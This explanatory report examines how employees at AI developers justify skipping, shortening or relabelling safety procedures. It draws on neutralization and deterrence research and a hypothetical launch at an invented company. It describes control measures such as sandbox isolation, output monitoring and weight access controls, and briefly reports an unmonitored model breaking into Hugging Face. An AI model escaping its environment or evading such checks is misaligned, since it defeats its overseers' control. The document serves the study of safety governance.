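# How staff at AI developers justify bypassing safety procedures, and what reduces it

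## Safety procedures at AI developers and the ways staff get round them

AI developers such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, train large AI models and sell access to them. Their staff have rules about how to test a model, who must review it, how to guard it against theft and when it may go on sale. A safety procedure is any such rule, whether the developer or the law imposes it. To bypass one is to knowingly skip, shorten, relabel or overrule it. Most of what researchers know about why employees do this comes from ordinary workplaces, where the rules concern matters such as passwords and confidential files, so applying it to AI developers takes some care.

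A developer's main safety rules are usually in its frontier safety framework, a published policy on which tests and safeguards its most capable models require. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework and Anthropic its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, says that newer laws in California, New York and the European Union are partly based on such frameworks. In May, OpenAI (2026) added a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices meet the Californian and European requirements.

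### From training to release

OpenAI has published enough detail to trace one model through the whole process. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides that process into research, internal deployment and external deployment.

During research the model runs in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that limits which files, tools and networks it can reach. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that a model in development may not yet have finished its safety training. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes three layers of isolation: the sandbox, virtual machines that separate the work from the computer underneath, and a network boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI also monitors everything the model produces at this stage and can stop the output within 35 seconds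 of an order. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the newer monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing bill. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* would also require structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and feedback) may continue.

Neither of OpenAI's frameworks lets a named officer waive isolation. Opening a network connection would presumably count as a change to critical infrastructure, and under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) more than one person should approve such a change.

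The dangerous-capability evaluations come next. They test whether the model could, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computer systems. OpenAI starts with automated tests that have preset warning scores. It may then run slower "deep dives" with outside experts or laboratory studies. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, uses the results to judge whether the model has crossed a threshold. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical needs them during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first Critical rating in September 2026, for the hacking abilities of a model named Astra. The committee also decides whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear, so it can in effect exempt one.

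The same committee reviews the safeguards and recommends for or against release, but the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the committee's members and chair. The board of directors can reverse a decision. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports from the leadership and, according to OpenAI (2025), can delay a release until the company has resolved safety concerns. Anthropic also holds a review before it lets staff use a new model internally. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the company's policy as giving a veto over big capability advances to senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from ordinary shareholders.

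Staff usually work with a model before the public does, and at OpenAI this takes the model out of the sandbox. It can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, 日本時事新聞 reported. Code review is an important safeguard here, since a colleague must read and approve an engineer's change before it takes effect. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists these reviews among the measures that can block harm from its models. OpenAI expects employees who use its coding agent, Codex, to run an automatic reviewer that sends risky-looking operations back to the user. The colleague reviewing a change, who is far below board level, usually has the power to approve it without proper scrutiny.

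Developers also use access controls, mainly to protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes encryption, detailed logs and a requirement that several people approve access. Any exception also needs those people's approval.

When OpenAI launches a model, it publishes a safety report, often called a system card, with the results of its tests. For models covered by the European rules, it also considers every six months whether to update the formal report on its most capable models. It has set some exceptions to this. For instance, no update is necessary if a more capable model is less than a month away. The company also decides for itself what to redact or summarise, for example to protect intellectual property.

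### Five forms of bypass

Suppose an invented company, Larkspur, has promised customers a model called Heron by Friday.

The simplest way to bypass a safety procedure is to skip a step. Larkspur's rules require a biological-weapons evaluation of the final version of Heron. The lead engineer knows that nobody has run it, but she ships Heron anyway because an earlier version passed.

Staff can also keep a safety step but shorten it. For example, a red team that should have two weeks to attack the model might get three days, and the launch form would still record its test as complete.

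Staff can get round a rule without changing it by calling the product something else. A manager describes Heron as an update to last year's model, although he knows it is a new one, because updates do not need a fresh review. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model derived from one below the High threshold ordinarily needs no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a significant jump in capability. This sensibly avoids pointless testing, but it also gives staff a reason to argue that a new model counts as derived.

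Staff who overrule a reviewer rely more on seniority than on ingenuity. At Larkspur, for example, the security reviewer blocks a release, but the head of sales, who has no authority over that decision, tells the release team to go ahead, and they do.

Staff also use unofficial workarounds. For example, a researcher who needs access to Heron's weights while the second approver is on holiday might borrow a colleague's login. She may be careful about it, encrypting her copy and deleting it afterwards. Security researchers use the term "shadow security" for protective practices that staff invent when the official rule does not fit their work.

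A skipped evaluation is missing from the file, while a shortened one leaves the file complete but with odd dates. Relabelling can leave a file with nothing wrong in it, because someone who knew that Heron was not an update still followed the rule for updates exactly. Counting bypasses by looking for missing tests will therefore miss most of the relabelling.

### Errors and authorised exceptions

An honest mistake is not a bypass. If a faulty dashboard at Larkspur had led Heron's engineer to believe that the evaluation had run, she would not have broken a rule. Staff can also leave out a safeguard because they misjudge the model. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026. According to its chief scientist, whose account Constantin refers to, this was because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. If that account is right, the lack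 of monitoring was an error. The distinction depends on what people knew at the time, which outsiders can seldom check.

Authorised exceptions can be hard to distinguish from bypassing. In principle, the person granting an exception has the authority to do so, understands what they are waiving and waives it openly. But at an AI developer, the people with that authority may also want the launch to go ahead, and the company itself wrote the rule.

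OpenAI states in its April 2025 framework that leadership can decide without the Safety Advisory Group's participation, and that the group cannot "filibuster". A chief executive who released a model against the group's advice, or without waiting for it, could therefore be acting within the rules. A head of product who did the same would be bypassing them, even though the model would be just as safe or unsafe.

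The same framework lets OpenAI lower its safeguards in response to competition, which an engineer might also use as an excuse for dropping one. If a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own, provided that it has rigorously confirmed the facts, judges that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change publicly and stays more protective than the rival. These conditions are real constraints, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

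Developers also change the rules themselves. Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It issued a substantially changed version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, as GovAI recounts, and by 8 July the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) was at version 3.4. thezvi concludes that the policy depends on trust, since the company can alter its contents at any time. OpenAI announced a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework in August 2026. When it makes a material change to its Frontier Governance Framework, it allows itself 30 days after the update to publish the reasons. A developer may have good reason to rewrite a rule that no longer fits the technology, but it can also use a rewrite to permit what the old rule would have treated as a bypass.

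Perhaps the best available test is whether someone with formal authority recorded the waiver and the reason for it before the launch. A reckless company could pass, because the test doesn't assess whether the rule was any good. Outsiders would also need to see the record, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that much of the relevant detail is confidential, which leaves companies "checking their own homework".

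### Why office research is the nearest evidence

Researchers in information security, the protection of data and computer systems, have spent decades studying why employees knowingly break protective rules when they have no wish to hurt their employer. A typical case is someone who emails a client's file to a private address to finish the work at home. The engineer who ships Heron without its evaluation also knows the rule and means the employer no harm.

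Some rules at AI developers are the same as those in other offices. Limits on who may copy a model's weights are ordinary information-security rules, and OpenAI aligns its security programme with ISO 27001, an international standard that companies in many industries use. Decisions to release a model are less similar, because the people making them may have written the safety policy or be able to change it, while office workers rarely have that control over a password policy. The stakes also differ. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Applying findings about offices to AI developers is therefore an inference, and it is stronger for borrowed logins than for a chief executive's decision to launch a model.

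### What the studies measure

Studies of rule-breaking measure one of three outcomes.

Stated intention is the easiest measure to collect. In a scenario survey, people read about a fictional employee who breaks a rule and say how likely they would be to do the same. The researcher can vary the story and ask about acts that nobody would confess to. However, respondents are guessing how they would behave, without the pressure of a launch deadline.

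Self-reported behaviour is what people say they have done. It concerns real events, but memory is unreliable, and some people will not admit on a form their employer might see that they broke a rule.

Data on observed behaviour comes from logs, inspections or staged tests, so it does not depend on staff remembering or admitting what they did. However, a log records what someone did, not whether they knew they were bypassing a procedure. For example, employers often send staff simulated phishing emails and count the clicks. A click is usually a mistake, so a course that reduces clicks has not necessarily reduced deliberate bypassing.

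Researchers often report survey results as correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A correlation of 0 means that two scores have no straight-line relation, and 1 means that they rise together in perfect step. If a survey finds a correlation of 0.3 between accepting excuses and intending to break a rule, squaring it gives 0.09, so differences in one score account for 9 per cent of the variation in the other. Among 200 employees whose scores follow the usual bell-shaped pattern, about 60 of the 100 who accept excuses most readily will also be in the upper half for intention, compared with about 40 of the other 100. With no correlation, it would be 50 in each group. A correlation of 0.3 is therefore a real tendency, but it is too weak to identify individuals reliably. It also doesn't show that accepting excuses leads people to break rules, because they may adopt the excuse after deciding to break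 the rule. When the same person answers both sets of questions in one sitting, habits such as always ticking the middle box can also inflate the correlation.

A field experiment gives an intervention to some people in a real workplace and compares their behaviour with that of others. The result is often a difference in percentage points. If 20 per cent of untrained staff share a password and 15 per cent of trained staff do, the difference is 5 percentage points, or one fewer sharer for every 20 people trained. Someone selling the training could truthfully call this a 25 per cent reduction, but the same is true of a fall from 4 per cent to 3, where the company must train 100 people to stop one from sharing. With 200 people in each group, chance alone could plausibly produce the 5-point gap. With 2,000 in each, the plausible range for the difference is roughly 3 to 7 points, so chance is a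 poor explanation if people were assigned at random.

### Four explanations

Researchers have offered four main explanations of why people break protective rules, and all four could apply to the same engineer. The first is that people accept the rule but use neutralization techniques, which are justifications that let them break it without feeling that they have done wrong. The second is weak deterrence, meaning that people expect any penalty to be unlikely, mild or slow to arrive. The third is that employees have a compliance budget, a limited amount of effort they will spend on protective rules, and that deadlines and workload use it up. The fourth combines the organisation's security culture, its shared beliefs and habits about how seriously to take protective rules, with the normalization of deviance, in which colleagues gradually come to accept a departure from a safety standard because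 nothing has yet gone wrong.

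## The view that ready excuses let people break rules they accept

People often break rules that they support. The sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza built a theory of teenage crime on this observation in *Techniques of Neutralization* (1957). They argued that most delinquents hold ordinary views about right and wrong but break the law when they have a justification that seems to suspend it for the occasion. They called these justifications techniques of neutralization. Security researchers later applied the theory to office workers.

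Sykes and Matza doubted the view of some of their colleagues that delinquents belonged to a subculture that reversed ordinary morality and considered stealing right. A boy who believed this would react to arrest with indignation, yet many delinquents seemed to feel guilt or shame. They often admired honest people, were choosy about their victims, and followed maxims such as not stealing from friends. They could also hardly escape the disapproval of their families, who usually thought crime was wrong even if they committed some themselves. Sykes and Matza admitted that much of the evidence about guilt consisted of clinical reports and the impressions of people who dealt with offenders.

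How can someone break a rule that they believe in? Sykes and Matza's answer is that hardly any rule applies without exceptions. Most people think killing is wrong but excuse a soldier in combat, and the criminal law accepts pleas such as self-defence, necessity and insanity. A delinquent adds some pleas of his own, which a court would reject. He has them ready before he acts, so his conscience does not stop him, and afterwards he can still think of himself as decent. (Researchers still disagree about whether the excuse really comes before the act.)

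If the same is true at AI developers, an engineer who skips an evaluation may still care about safety. She might argue for evaluations in meetings, run them properly most weeks and disapprove of a rival company that skips them, but have a reason for treating this launch as an exception.

### The techniques

Sykes and Matza described five techniques. In the denial of responsibility, the offender sees the act as an accident or blames forces outside his control, such as bad parents or bad company. In the denial of injury, he accepts that he did it but thinks nobody really suffered. He may say that he only "borrowed" the car, or that the owner can afford the repairs.

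In denial of the victim, the rule-breaker admits the harm but thinks the victim deserved it, as when a pupil wrecks the classroom of an unfair teacher. Sykes and Matza also included a milder version, in which the victim is absent, unknown or abstract and so hardly comes to mind. This version is probably more relevant at AI developers, because the staff don't know most of the people a dangerous model might hurt.

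In the condemnation of the condemners, the offender changes the subject to his accusers and says they are hypocrites or have a grudge against him. In the appeal to higher loyalties, he says he broke the rule for a person, group or cause to which he felt he owed more. A typical phrase is "I didn't do it for myself".

Later researchers added many more excuses. The defence of necessity is the claim that circumstances left no acceptable alternative. In the metaphor of the ledger, a person treats good conduct as credit that permits an occasional violation. The claim of normalcy is that everyone breaks the rule. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) defines postponement as putting off the moral question.

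By the 2010s the list had become unwieldy, and different researchers used different names for much the same excuse. Kaptein and van Helvoort (2019), in *A Model of Neutralization Techniques*, tried to tidy it up. They collected 1,251 different examples from the academic and professional literature and sorted them into four groups:

- Distorting the facts: the person misdescribes what happened, so that no violation seems to have taken place. Denial of injury belongs here.
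- Negating the norm: the person accepts the facts but argues that the rule does not settle the matter. This group includes the condemnation of the condemners, the appeal to higher loyalties, the ledger and the claim of normalcy.
- Blaming the circumstances: the person admits that the act was wrong but blames the situation, for example a lack of options, an overload of work or an order from the boss.
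- Hiding behind oneself: the person blames an inner failing, such as weak self-control.

Each group contains three techniques and each technique has five variants, which makes 60 variants. Kaptein and van Helvoort order the groups by how many other excuses remain if one fails. Someone whose version of the facts is disproved can still dispute the rule, then blame the circumstances and finally plead weakness. An engineer who has skipped an evaluation might first say that it was practically finished and eventually say that she was exhausted.

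Kaptein and van Helvoort checked the scheme by asking nine academics and practitioners to classify 30 of the examples. The judges matched Kaptein and van Helvoort's choice of technique in 93 per cent of cases and their choice of variant in 85 per cent. So outsiders can label excuses fairly consistently, at least in a small test. The label doesn't show whether an excuse is false, though, because some people really do have no alternative.

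### An evaluation that needs two more days

It is Thursday at Larkspur, the invented company from the previous section. Heron goes on sale tomorrow, but its biological-weapons evaluation needs two more days. The lead engineer knows that the rules require a finished evaluation, and she agrees that they should. Each technique gives her an excuse, and nearly all of these excuses would be sound reasons if some particular fact were true.

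| Technique | What she might tell herself | What would make it a sound reason |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of responsibility | "My director set the date, so this is his decision." | The director has the authority to waive the evaluation and has done so in writing, knowing that it is unfinished. |
| Denial of injury | "Heron is almost the same as the last version, and that one passed." | A completed comparison shows that Heron is no better at dangerous biology than the last version. |
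| Denial of the victim | "The customers insisted on Friday, so they can live with the risk." | Only those customers could come to harm, and they agreed after learning that the evaluation was unfinished. |
| Condemnation of the condemners | "The safety team invents hurdles and ignores its own rules." | The evaluation gives dangerous and harmless models the same score. |
| Appeal to higher loyalties | "The whole company is counting on this launch." | A two-day delay would do more harm than an untested release, and someone with the authority to weigh the two agrees. |
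| Defence of necessity | "I have no choice." | Waiting would itself be dangerous, for instance because Heron fixes a flaw that attackers are exploiting now. |
| Metaphor of the ledger | "I have done every other evaluation by the book." | Nothing would. Her record is no evidence about Heron. |
| Claim of normalcy | "Every team ships with something still running." | A written rule allows this kind of evaluation to finish after launch. |
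| Postponement | "I'll finish it on Sunday, and we can fix any problem then." | Larkspur can withdraw Heron on Sunday, and nobody could do lasting harm with it before then. |

Heron could be dangerous even if the safety team is as hypocritical as she thinks. Only a fault in the evaluation would help her case. The customers' consent doesn't help either, because a biological weapon would also harm people who aren't Larkspur's customers.

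Postponement is harder to dismiss because it is often partly true. If Larkspur runs Heron on its own servers, it can switch the model off on Sunday, but it can't recall instructions that somebody obtained from it before then. If Larkspur lets customers download the weights, it can't recall Heron at all.

Even with a sound reason, the engineer has no authority to waive the evaluation herself. If waiting really is dangerous, she can call someone who has that authority. Shipping without approval would still be a bypass, although most people would forgive it if the danger was real and nobody answered her call.

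A rough way to tell an excuse from a reason is to imagine it written on the launch form. A reason such as "The last version passed, and the attached comparison shows no gain in biology" would look normal there, while an excuse such as "I have done every other evaluation by the book" would look out of place.

### Siponen and Vance's survey

The best-known test of the theory in information security is a scenario survey by Siponen and Vance (2010), *Neutralization*. They first asked 111 security experts and managers in Finnish organisations which violations were most common and serious, and used the 54 replies to write three scenarios. Pekka copies a customer database, including credit card numbers, to an unencrypted USB drive to work on while travelling. Seija leaves her computer logged in for others to use because her manager told her to. Hannu, on a business trip, gives his password to a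 co-worker who needs a file.

Respondents estimated the chance that they would do the same. They also rated three statements for each of six techniques: denial of responsibility, denial of injury, condemnation of the condemners, appeal to higher loyalties, defence of necessity and the metaphor of the ledger. The remaining questions were about penalties. For formal sanctions, respondents rated from 0 to 10 how likely a sanction was and how much of a problem it would be, and Siponen and Vance multiplied the two answers. Someone who answered 5 and 6 would score 30 out of 100, which was about the average for two of the three pairs of questions.

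| Factor | Typical statement or question | Correlation with intention to break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to higher loyalties | Breaking the policy is all right to get a job done | 0.66 |
| Defence of necessity | It is all right under a tight deadline | 0.57 |
| Metaphor of the ledger | My hard work makes up for an occasional violation | 0.55 |
| Denial of injury | It is OK if no harm results | 0.53 |
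| Condemnation of the condemners | It is less wrong if the policy is unreasonable | 0.45 |
| Denial of responsibility | It is OK if you don't understand the policy | 0.34 |
| Informal sanctions | Would you lose your co-workers' respect? | −0.30 |
| Formal sanctions | Would you receive a formal reprimand? | −0.28 |
| Shame | Would you be ashamed if others knew? | −0.26 |

These correlations are large for a survey of this kind. Squaring them, as in the previous section, shows that differences in the appeal to higher loyalties account for about 44 per cent of the variation in intention, compared with about 8 per cent for formal sanctions.

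Siponen and Vance then put all the factors into one statistical model. They used partial least squares, which combines several answers into a score for each factor and estimates how strongly each score predicts intention when the others stay constant. They combined the six techniques into a single neutralization factor. Vance, Siponen and Straub (2020) later reported in *Effects of Sanctions, Moral Beliefs, and Neutralization on Information Security Policy Violations* that this factor predicted intention over and above the sanctions, and that the sanctions stopped being statistically significant once it was in the model.

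A simplified calculation from the published correlations shows how a factor can fade like this. Take only formal sanctions and the appeal to higher loyalties, which have a correlation of −0.34 with each other. With higher loyalties held constant, the coefficient for sanctions is

(−0.28 + 0.66 × 0.34) ÷ (1 − 0.34²) ≈ −0.06.

When higher loyalties are held constant, the link between sanctions and intention shrinks from −0.28 to almost nothing. The link between higher loyalties and intention barely changes when sanctions are held constant, falling from 0.66 to 0.64. So people who expected a penalty were less inclined to break the rule mainly because they were also less inclined to accept the excuse.

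Penalties may still be useful. If the prospect of a reprimand makes people less willing to excuse themselves, a statistical model that controls for excuses leaves out that part of the penalty's effect.

The survey's wording is a bigger problem. Sykes and Matza's theory is about people who accept a rule but make an exception to it. Someone who thinks security policies are nonsense would also agree that it is all right to violate one to get a job done, and would score high on neutralization despite having no scruples about breaking the rules. The condemnation statements have a similar weakness, because it is a respectable moral opinion that an unreasonable rule binds people less, and in some companies the rule may well be unreasonable.

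Denial of responsibility had the weakest correlation, but the three statements used to measure it are about being unsure of the policy, not understanding it or never having seen it advertised. Someone in that position isn't knowingly breaking a rule, so the low correlation is weak evidence about an engineer who blames her director.

The scenarios may also have favoured some excuses. Pekka, Seija and Hannu all expect to save their company time, which is close to the idea of breaking a policy to get a job done. This may partly explain why the appeal to higher loyalties came first.

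Siponen and Vance checked whether answering everything on one questionnaire had inflated the results. They estimated that the shared method explained about 1 per cent of the variation in the answers, while the factors they meant to measure explained about 71 per cent. However, they had to leave out intention, the answer that matters most here, because they had measured it with a single question.

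### Later surveys

Vance and colleagues extended the model in a survey of 615 employees of one multinational company, spread across 48 countries. The company's security manager helped write six new scenarios, such as reading confidential documents or letting children play on a work laptop. Neutralization again predicted intention, with a standardised coefficient of 0.20. An employee whose acceptance of excuses is one standard deviation higher than that of an otherwise similar colleague will typically have an intention score a fifth of a standard deviation higher. The coefficients for formal and informal sanctions were 0.01 and 0.07, and neither was statistically significant. The researchers found no sign that the effect of neutralization depended on the cultural values they measured. Only about 12 per cent of the employees thought to have seen the invitation took part, although early and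 late respondents reported similar intentions.

The strongest predictor was moral belief, which the 2010 model had left out. This measure of whether respondents thought the act in the scenario was right or wrong had a coefficient of −0.47. Adding neutralization to the model raised the share of variation explained from 13 to 22 per cent, and adding moral belief after that raised it to 36 per cent.

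This is awkward for the theory. Perhaps some respondents saw nothing wrong with the act because an excuse had already convinced them it was acceptable, in which case moral belief partly measures successful neutralization. But others may never have thought that sharing a password was wrong, so they have nothing to neutralize, and taking away their excuses would change little. The survey cannot separate the two groups. The same question arises at an AI developer, because Sykes and Matza's theory applies to an engineer who skips an evaluation they believe in but not to one who always thought it pointless.

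King and Paul (2024), in *Neutralization Tendencies in Information Systems Security Violations*, tested the six techniques separately on 206 people in the United States, more than half of them from academic institutions. Their scenario described employees who avoid logging off. The defence of necessity (0.375) and the metaphor of the ledger (0.265) predicted intention, but the other four did not. The appeal to higher loyalties, which had ranked first in Finland, had a slightly negative and statistically insignificant coefficient.

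Studies of other violations pointed to different techniques. Siponen, Vance and Willison studied software piracy and recommended countering the condemnation of the condemners and the appeal to higher loyalties, according to Copyright Evidence's summary, *Siponen, Vance and Willison (2012)*. In *High-Risk Deviant Decisions*, Trinkle, Warkentin and colleagues (2021) found that the denial of responsibility mattered among future auditors.

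Some of this variety may be real, because different situations offer different excuses. Someone who stays logged in, for example, doesn't need to appeal to a grand cause. But some of it is probably statistical. In Siponen and Vance's data, the six techniques had correlations of between 0.50 and 0.77 with one another, so people who accepted one excuse tended to accept the rest. A model that enters the techniques separately has to estimate the effect of each one, and with 206 respondents, a few different answers could change those estimates a good deal. The surveys support the general claim that people who accept excuses are more willing to break rules, but they are a poor guide to which excuse an AI developer should worry about most.

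The auditor study is relevant here because auditors, like people who evaluate AI models, have to report problems that the people paying them would rather not hear about. Trinkle and colleagues asked future auditors about altering working papers to hide a security problem in a client's accounting system. Doing this can end an auditor's career, and the researchers wanted to know whether excuses still played a part when the penalty was so severe.

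Sanctions clearly reduced the intention to falsify the papers, unlike in the two surveys by Vance and his colleagues. But some respondents might still have justified the act by denying responsibility, for example by arguing that a supervisor had pressured them. If evaluators at AI developers are similar, which is an inference from another profession, a severe penalty might not be enough when the pressure to launch comes from their own manager.

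People also seem to make excuses more readily on some days than on others. King and Paul cite a 2019 study by D'Arcy and Teh that provided evidence of such variation within the same person. The study examined whether demanding security requirements cause frustration and fatigue, and whether people then turn to excuses. An engineer who would reject an excuse in a quiet month may therefore accept it in launch week, so a company could not solve the problem just by hiring people of good character.

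### Unapproved AI tools

The unapproved use of AI tools at work would be a natural subject for a new test of the theory, because it is common, recent and usually well meant. In a Cybernews survey reported in IT Brew's *Will shadow AI get worse in 2026* (2025), 59 per cent of 1,000 US employees said they used AI tools their employer had not approved. KPMG's *Shadow AI is already here* (2025) reports that 44 per cent of employees have used AI in ways that break policies and guidelines.

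These figures show how common the behaviour is, but not how people justify it. Some of it may need no justification. According to the Cybernews survey, 77 per cent of companies have a policy on the personal use of AI, but in KPMG's figures only 41 per cent of employees say their organisation has one on generative AI. The two surveys asked different people about slightly different things, but the gap suggests that some employees don't know about the rule and break it by mistake. The Cybernews survey also found that only 52 per cent of employers provide approved AI products. A worker without one who pastes a report into a public chatbot might say, perhaps correctly, that she had no other way to finish on time.

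To test the theory, researchers would have to find employees who know the rule, agree with it and have an approved tool that does the job. They could then ask those who still use an unapproved tool how they justify it to themselves.

### "A rival will release first"

Staff at an AI developer would easily think of two arguments for launching on time: a rival will release first, and the company's mission requires it to lead. Both can work as appeals to higher loyalties.

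The mission argument is the clearer case. Suppose Larkspur's founders started the company so that careful people would build powerful AI before careless ones did. On Thursday evening the engineer tells herself that Larkspur can't do this unless it stays in front. She still accepts the evaluation rule. She agrees that untested models are dangerous and would be appalled to see a competitor release one. But she now has a second duty that seems to outrank the rule, as loyalty to friends does for a delinquent who breaks the law for them.

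Kaptein and van Helvoort call this variant the appeal to higher goals. They note that a noble cause makes an especially attractive excuse because it makes the bad behaviour look good. In the case of Pekka and his USB drive, the rule protects his customers' credit card numbers, and his excuse is that he will save the company time and money. Most people can see that protecting the card numbers matters more. At Larkspur, the rule and the excuse both seem to protect the public, so the engineer can skip a safety test without feeling that she has given up safety for something else. That probably makes her excuse more comfortable than Pekka's.

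"A rival will release first" is a prediction that can support more than one technique. If the engineer means that someone will do it anyway, probably worse, she is playing down her own violation by comparison. Kaptein and van Helvoort put that excuse in the same group but under a different technique. If she means that her decision makes no difference because the rival's will determine the outcome, she is denying responsibility. The prediction becomes an appeal to higher loyalties when she adds who will suffer if the rival wins, such as her colleagues, the company or everyone who would be safer if Larkspur led. People often leave that part unsaid because their colleagues already believe it.

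Either argument could be sound. For Heron, a rival would have to be ready to release within the next two days, the rival's model would have to be more dangerous, and Heron's release would have to reduce the danger. The last condition is easy to overlook, and it may not hold, because the rival may launch anyway and leave the public with two risky models.

The evaluation also takes only two days, while Larkspur's lead is a matter of months or years. If the engineer worries that always waiting two days will eventually lose the company its lead, they can openly ask the people who write the rules for a faster evaluation or a different rule. That worry is a fair argument for such a change, but a much weaker one for quietly skipping this evaluation. Skipping it also wouldn't fit OpenAI's exception for competition, since the rival has released nothing yet and the engineer has told nobody.

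The office research suggests, if anything, that the staff who care most about the mission will be less ready to break rules for it. King and Paul found that people with a stronger business orientation, meaning a focus on customers, competitors and cooperation across the company, were slightly less likely to accept the appeal to higher loyalties (−0.181). They also cite work by Teh and colleagues, who found that employees more committed to their organisation made fewer excuses for breaking security rules.

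Commitment to an employer differs somewhat from commitment to a cause, so these results may not carry over to a company like Larkspur. Teh and colleagues also found more excuses among employees who faced conflicting demands in their roles. The engineer faces much the same conflict on Thursday, since her company wants Heron both fully tested and on sale in the morning.

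## The view that people break rules when they expect no penalty

Deterrence theorists hold that people are less likely to break a rule when they expect to be caught, and when they expect the punishment to be severe and quick. The engineer who ships Heron without its evaluation may have an excuse ready, but she may also have noticed that nobody at Larkspur has ever been punished for doing this. Deterrence theorists would look first at that lack of punishment.

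*Common Misunderstandings of Deterrence Theory in Information Systems Research* (Siponen, Soliman and Vance, 2022) traces this view to Thomas Hobbes, Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham. Beccaria believed that self-interest inclines everyone to crime, and Bentham believed that people seek pleasure and avoid pain, so both wanted punishments that would outweigh the temptation. Many later writers dismissed this as a crude picture of human nature. In 1975 the criminologist Jack Gibbs objected that they lacked the evidence to do so, and he set out to turn the idea into a testable theory. Security researchers borrowed it in the 1980s, and it is now one of the theories they use most.

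Gibbs thought people could learn from their own punishment (specific deterrence) or from seeing others punished (general deterrence). Staff at a company that has never disciplined anyone for skipping a review have had no chance to learn in either way.

### A skipped review in numbers

In its simplest form, the theory is that someone breaks a rule when

B > p × F,

where B is the benefit of breaking it, p is the chance of detection and F is the cost of the penalty to that person. All three are the person's own estimates.

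Suppose Larkspur's engineer could release Heron on time by skipping a code review. Doing so is worth $5,000 to her, mostly through her bonus. She puts the chance of detection at 5 per cent and the penalty, a lost promotion, at $40,000. The expected penalty is 0.05 × $40,000 = $2,000, less than the $5,000 gain, so she skips the review.

| Situation | Chance of detection | Penalty | Expected penalty | Does she skip the review? |
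|---|---|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 5% | $40,000 | $2,000 | Yes |
| Larkspur triples detection | 15% | $40,000 | $6,000 | No |
| Larkspur triples the penalty | 5% | $120,000 | $6,000 | No |
| Larkspur triples the penalty, but detection falls | 1% | $120,000 | $1,200 | Yes |

She would stop skipping reviews if the chance of detection rose above 12.5 per cent or the penalty rose above $100,000, with the other unchanged.

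In this calculation, tripling the chance of detection has the same effect as tripling the penalty. In practice, an employer can raise the penalty only so far, because it can do little worse than dismiss someone. Trinkle and colleagues also cite criminological research in which the certainty of punishment deterred people more than its severity or speed did. Delay lowers the expected penalty. If the engineer gives a penalty that is a year away only four-fifths of its full weight, the expected penalty falls from $2,000 to $1,600.

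### Disapproval and shame

Employers are not the only people who punish. Colleagues may think less of someone who skips a review, which researchers call an informal sanction, and the person may also feel ashamed. With these costs included, she breaks the rule when

B > (p × F) + (q × D) + S,

where q is the chance that her colleagues find out, D is the cost to her of their disapproval, and S is the shame she would feel even if nobody ever knew.

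Her teammates can see which changes went in without a review, so q might be 50 per cent. If their disapproval would be as bad for her as losing $4,000, and her own shame as bad as losing $1,500, the total is $2,000 + $2,000 + $1,500 = $5,500. She now waits for the review, although Larkspur's own penalty hasn't changed.

Gibbs wanted to restrict the theory to legal punishment. Siponen and colleagues would include informal sanctions that work through fear or the avoidance of pain. On either definition, informal sanctions such as shame link this theory to the one about excuses. If an excuse removes her shame, the total falls to $4,000 and she skips the review again. That would fit Siponen and Vance's finding that sanctions no longer predicted intention once the model included excuses.

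### Evidence from surveys

Early evidence came from a survey of 1,211 randomly selected organisations. In *Effective IS Security*, Straub (1990) concluded from it that deterrent procedures and preventive security software significantly reduced computer abuse. An earlier conference paper, *Controlling Computer Abuse* (Straub, 1987), describes the study as a victimization survey, meaning that the organisations reported abuse they had suffered.

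Organisations can only report the abuse they discover, and those with tighter security probably discover more of it, so the real difference in abuse may be larger than the one Straub measured. However, preventive software also stops people who aren't afraid of punishment, so part of the improvement may not come from deterrence. A survey taken at one time also can't rule out that well-run organisations have both better procedures and more honest staff.

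D'Arcy, Hovav and Galletta (2009), in *User Awareness of Security Countermeasures and Its Impact on Information Systems Misuse*, surveyed 269 computer users in eight companies. They concluded that making staff aware of the security policy, training them and monitoring their computers deterred misuse. Staff who knew about these measures expected more certain and more severe sanctions. Those who expected severe sanctions were less inclined to misuse the systems, but the expected certainty of sanctions made no significant difference once the model included severity.

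In *A Meta-Analysis of Deterrence Theory in Information Security Policy Compliance Research*, Trang and Brendel (2019) pooled 35 studies with 10,547 observations in all and corrected the correlations for unreliable measurement.

| What people expected | Studies | Average correlation with following the rules |
|---|---|---|
| A formal penalty is likely | 33 | 0.33 |
| A formal penalty would be severe | 28 | 0.29 |
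| An informal penalty is likely | 4 | 0.31 |
| An informal penalty would be severe | 4 | 0.23 |
| A penalty would come quickly | 4 | 0.22 |

All five correlations are positive, as the theory predicts, but even the largest accounts for only about 11 per cent of the variation in compliance. The correlations also vary a good deal between settings. Trang and Brendel estimate that the correlation between certainty of punishment and compliance would fall between 0.11 and 0.56 in 80 per cent of settings.

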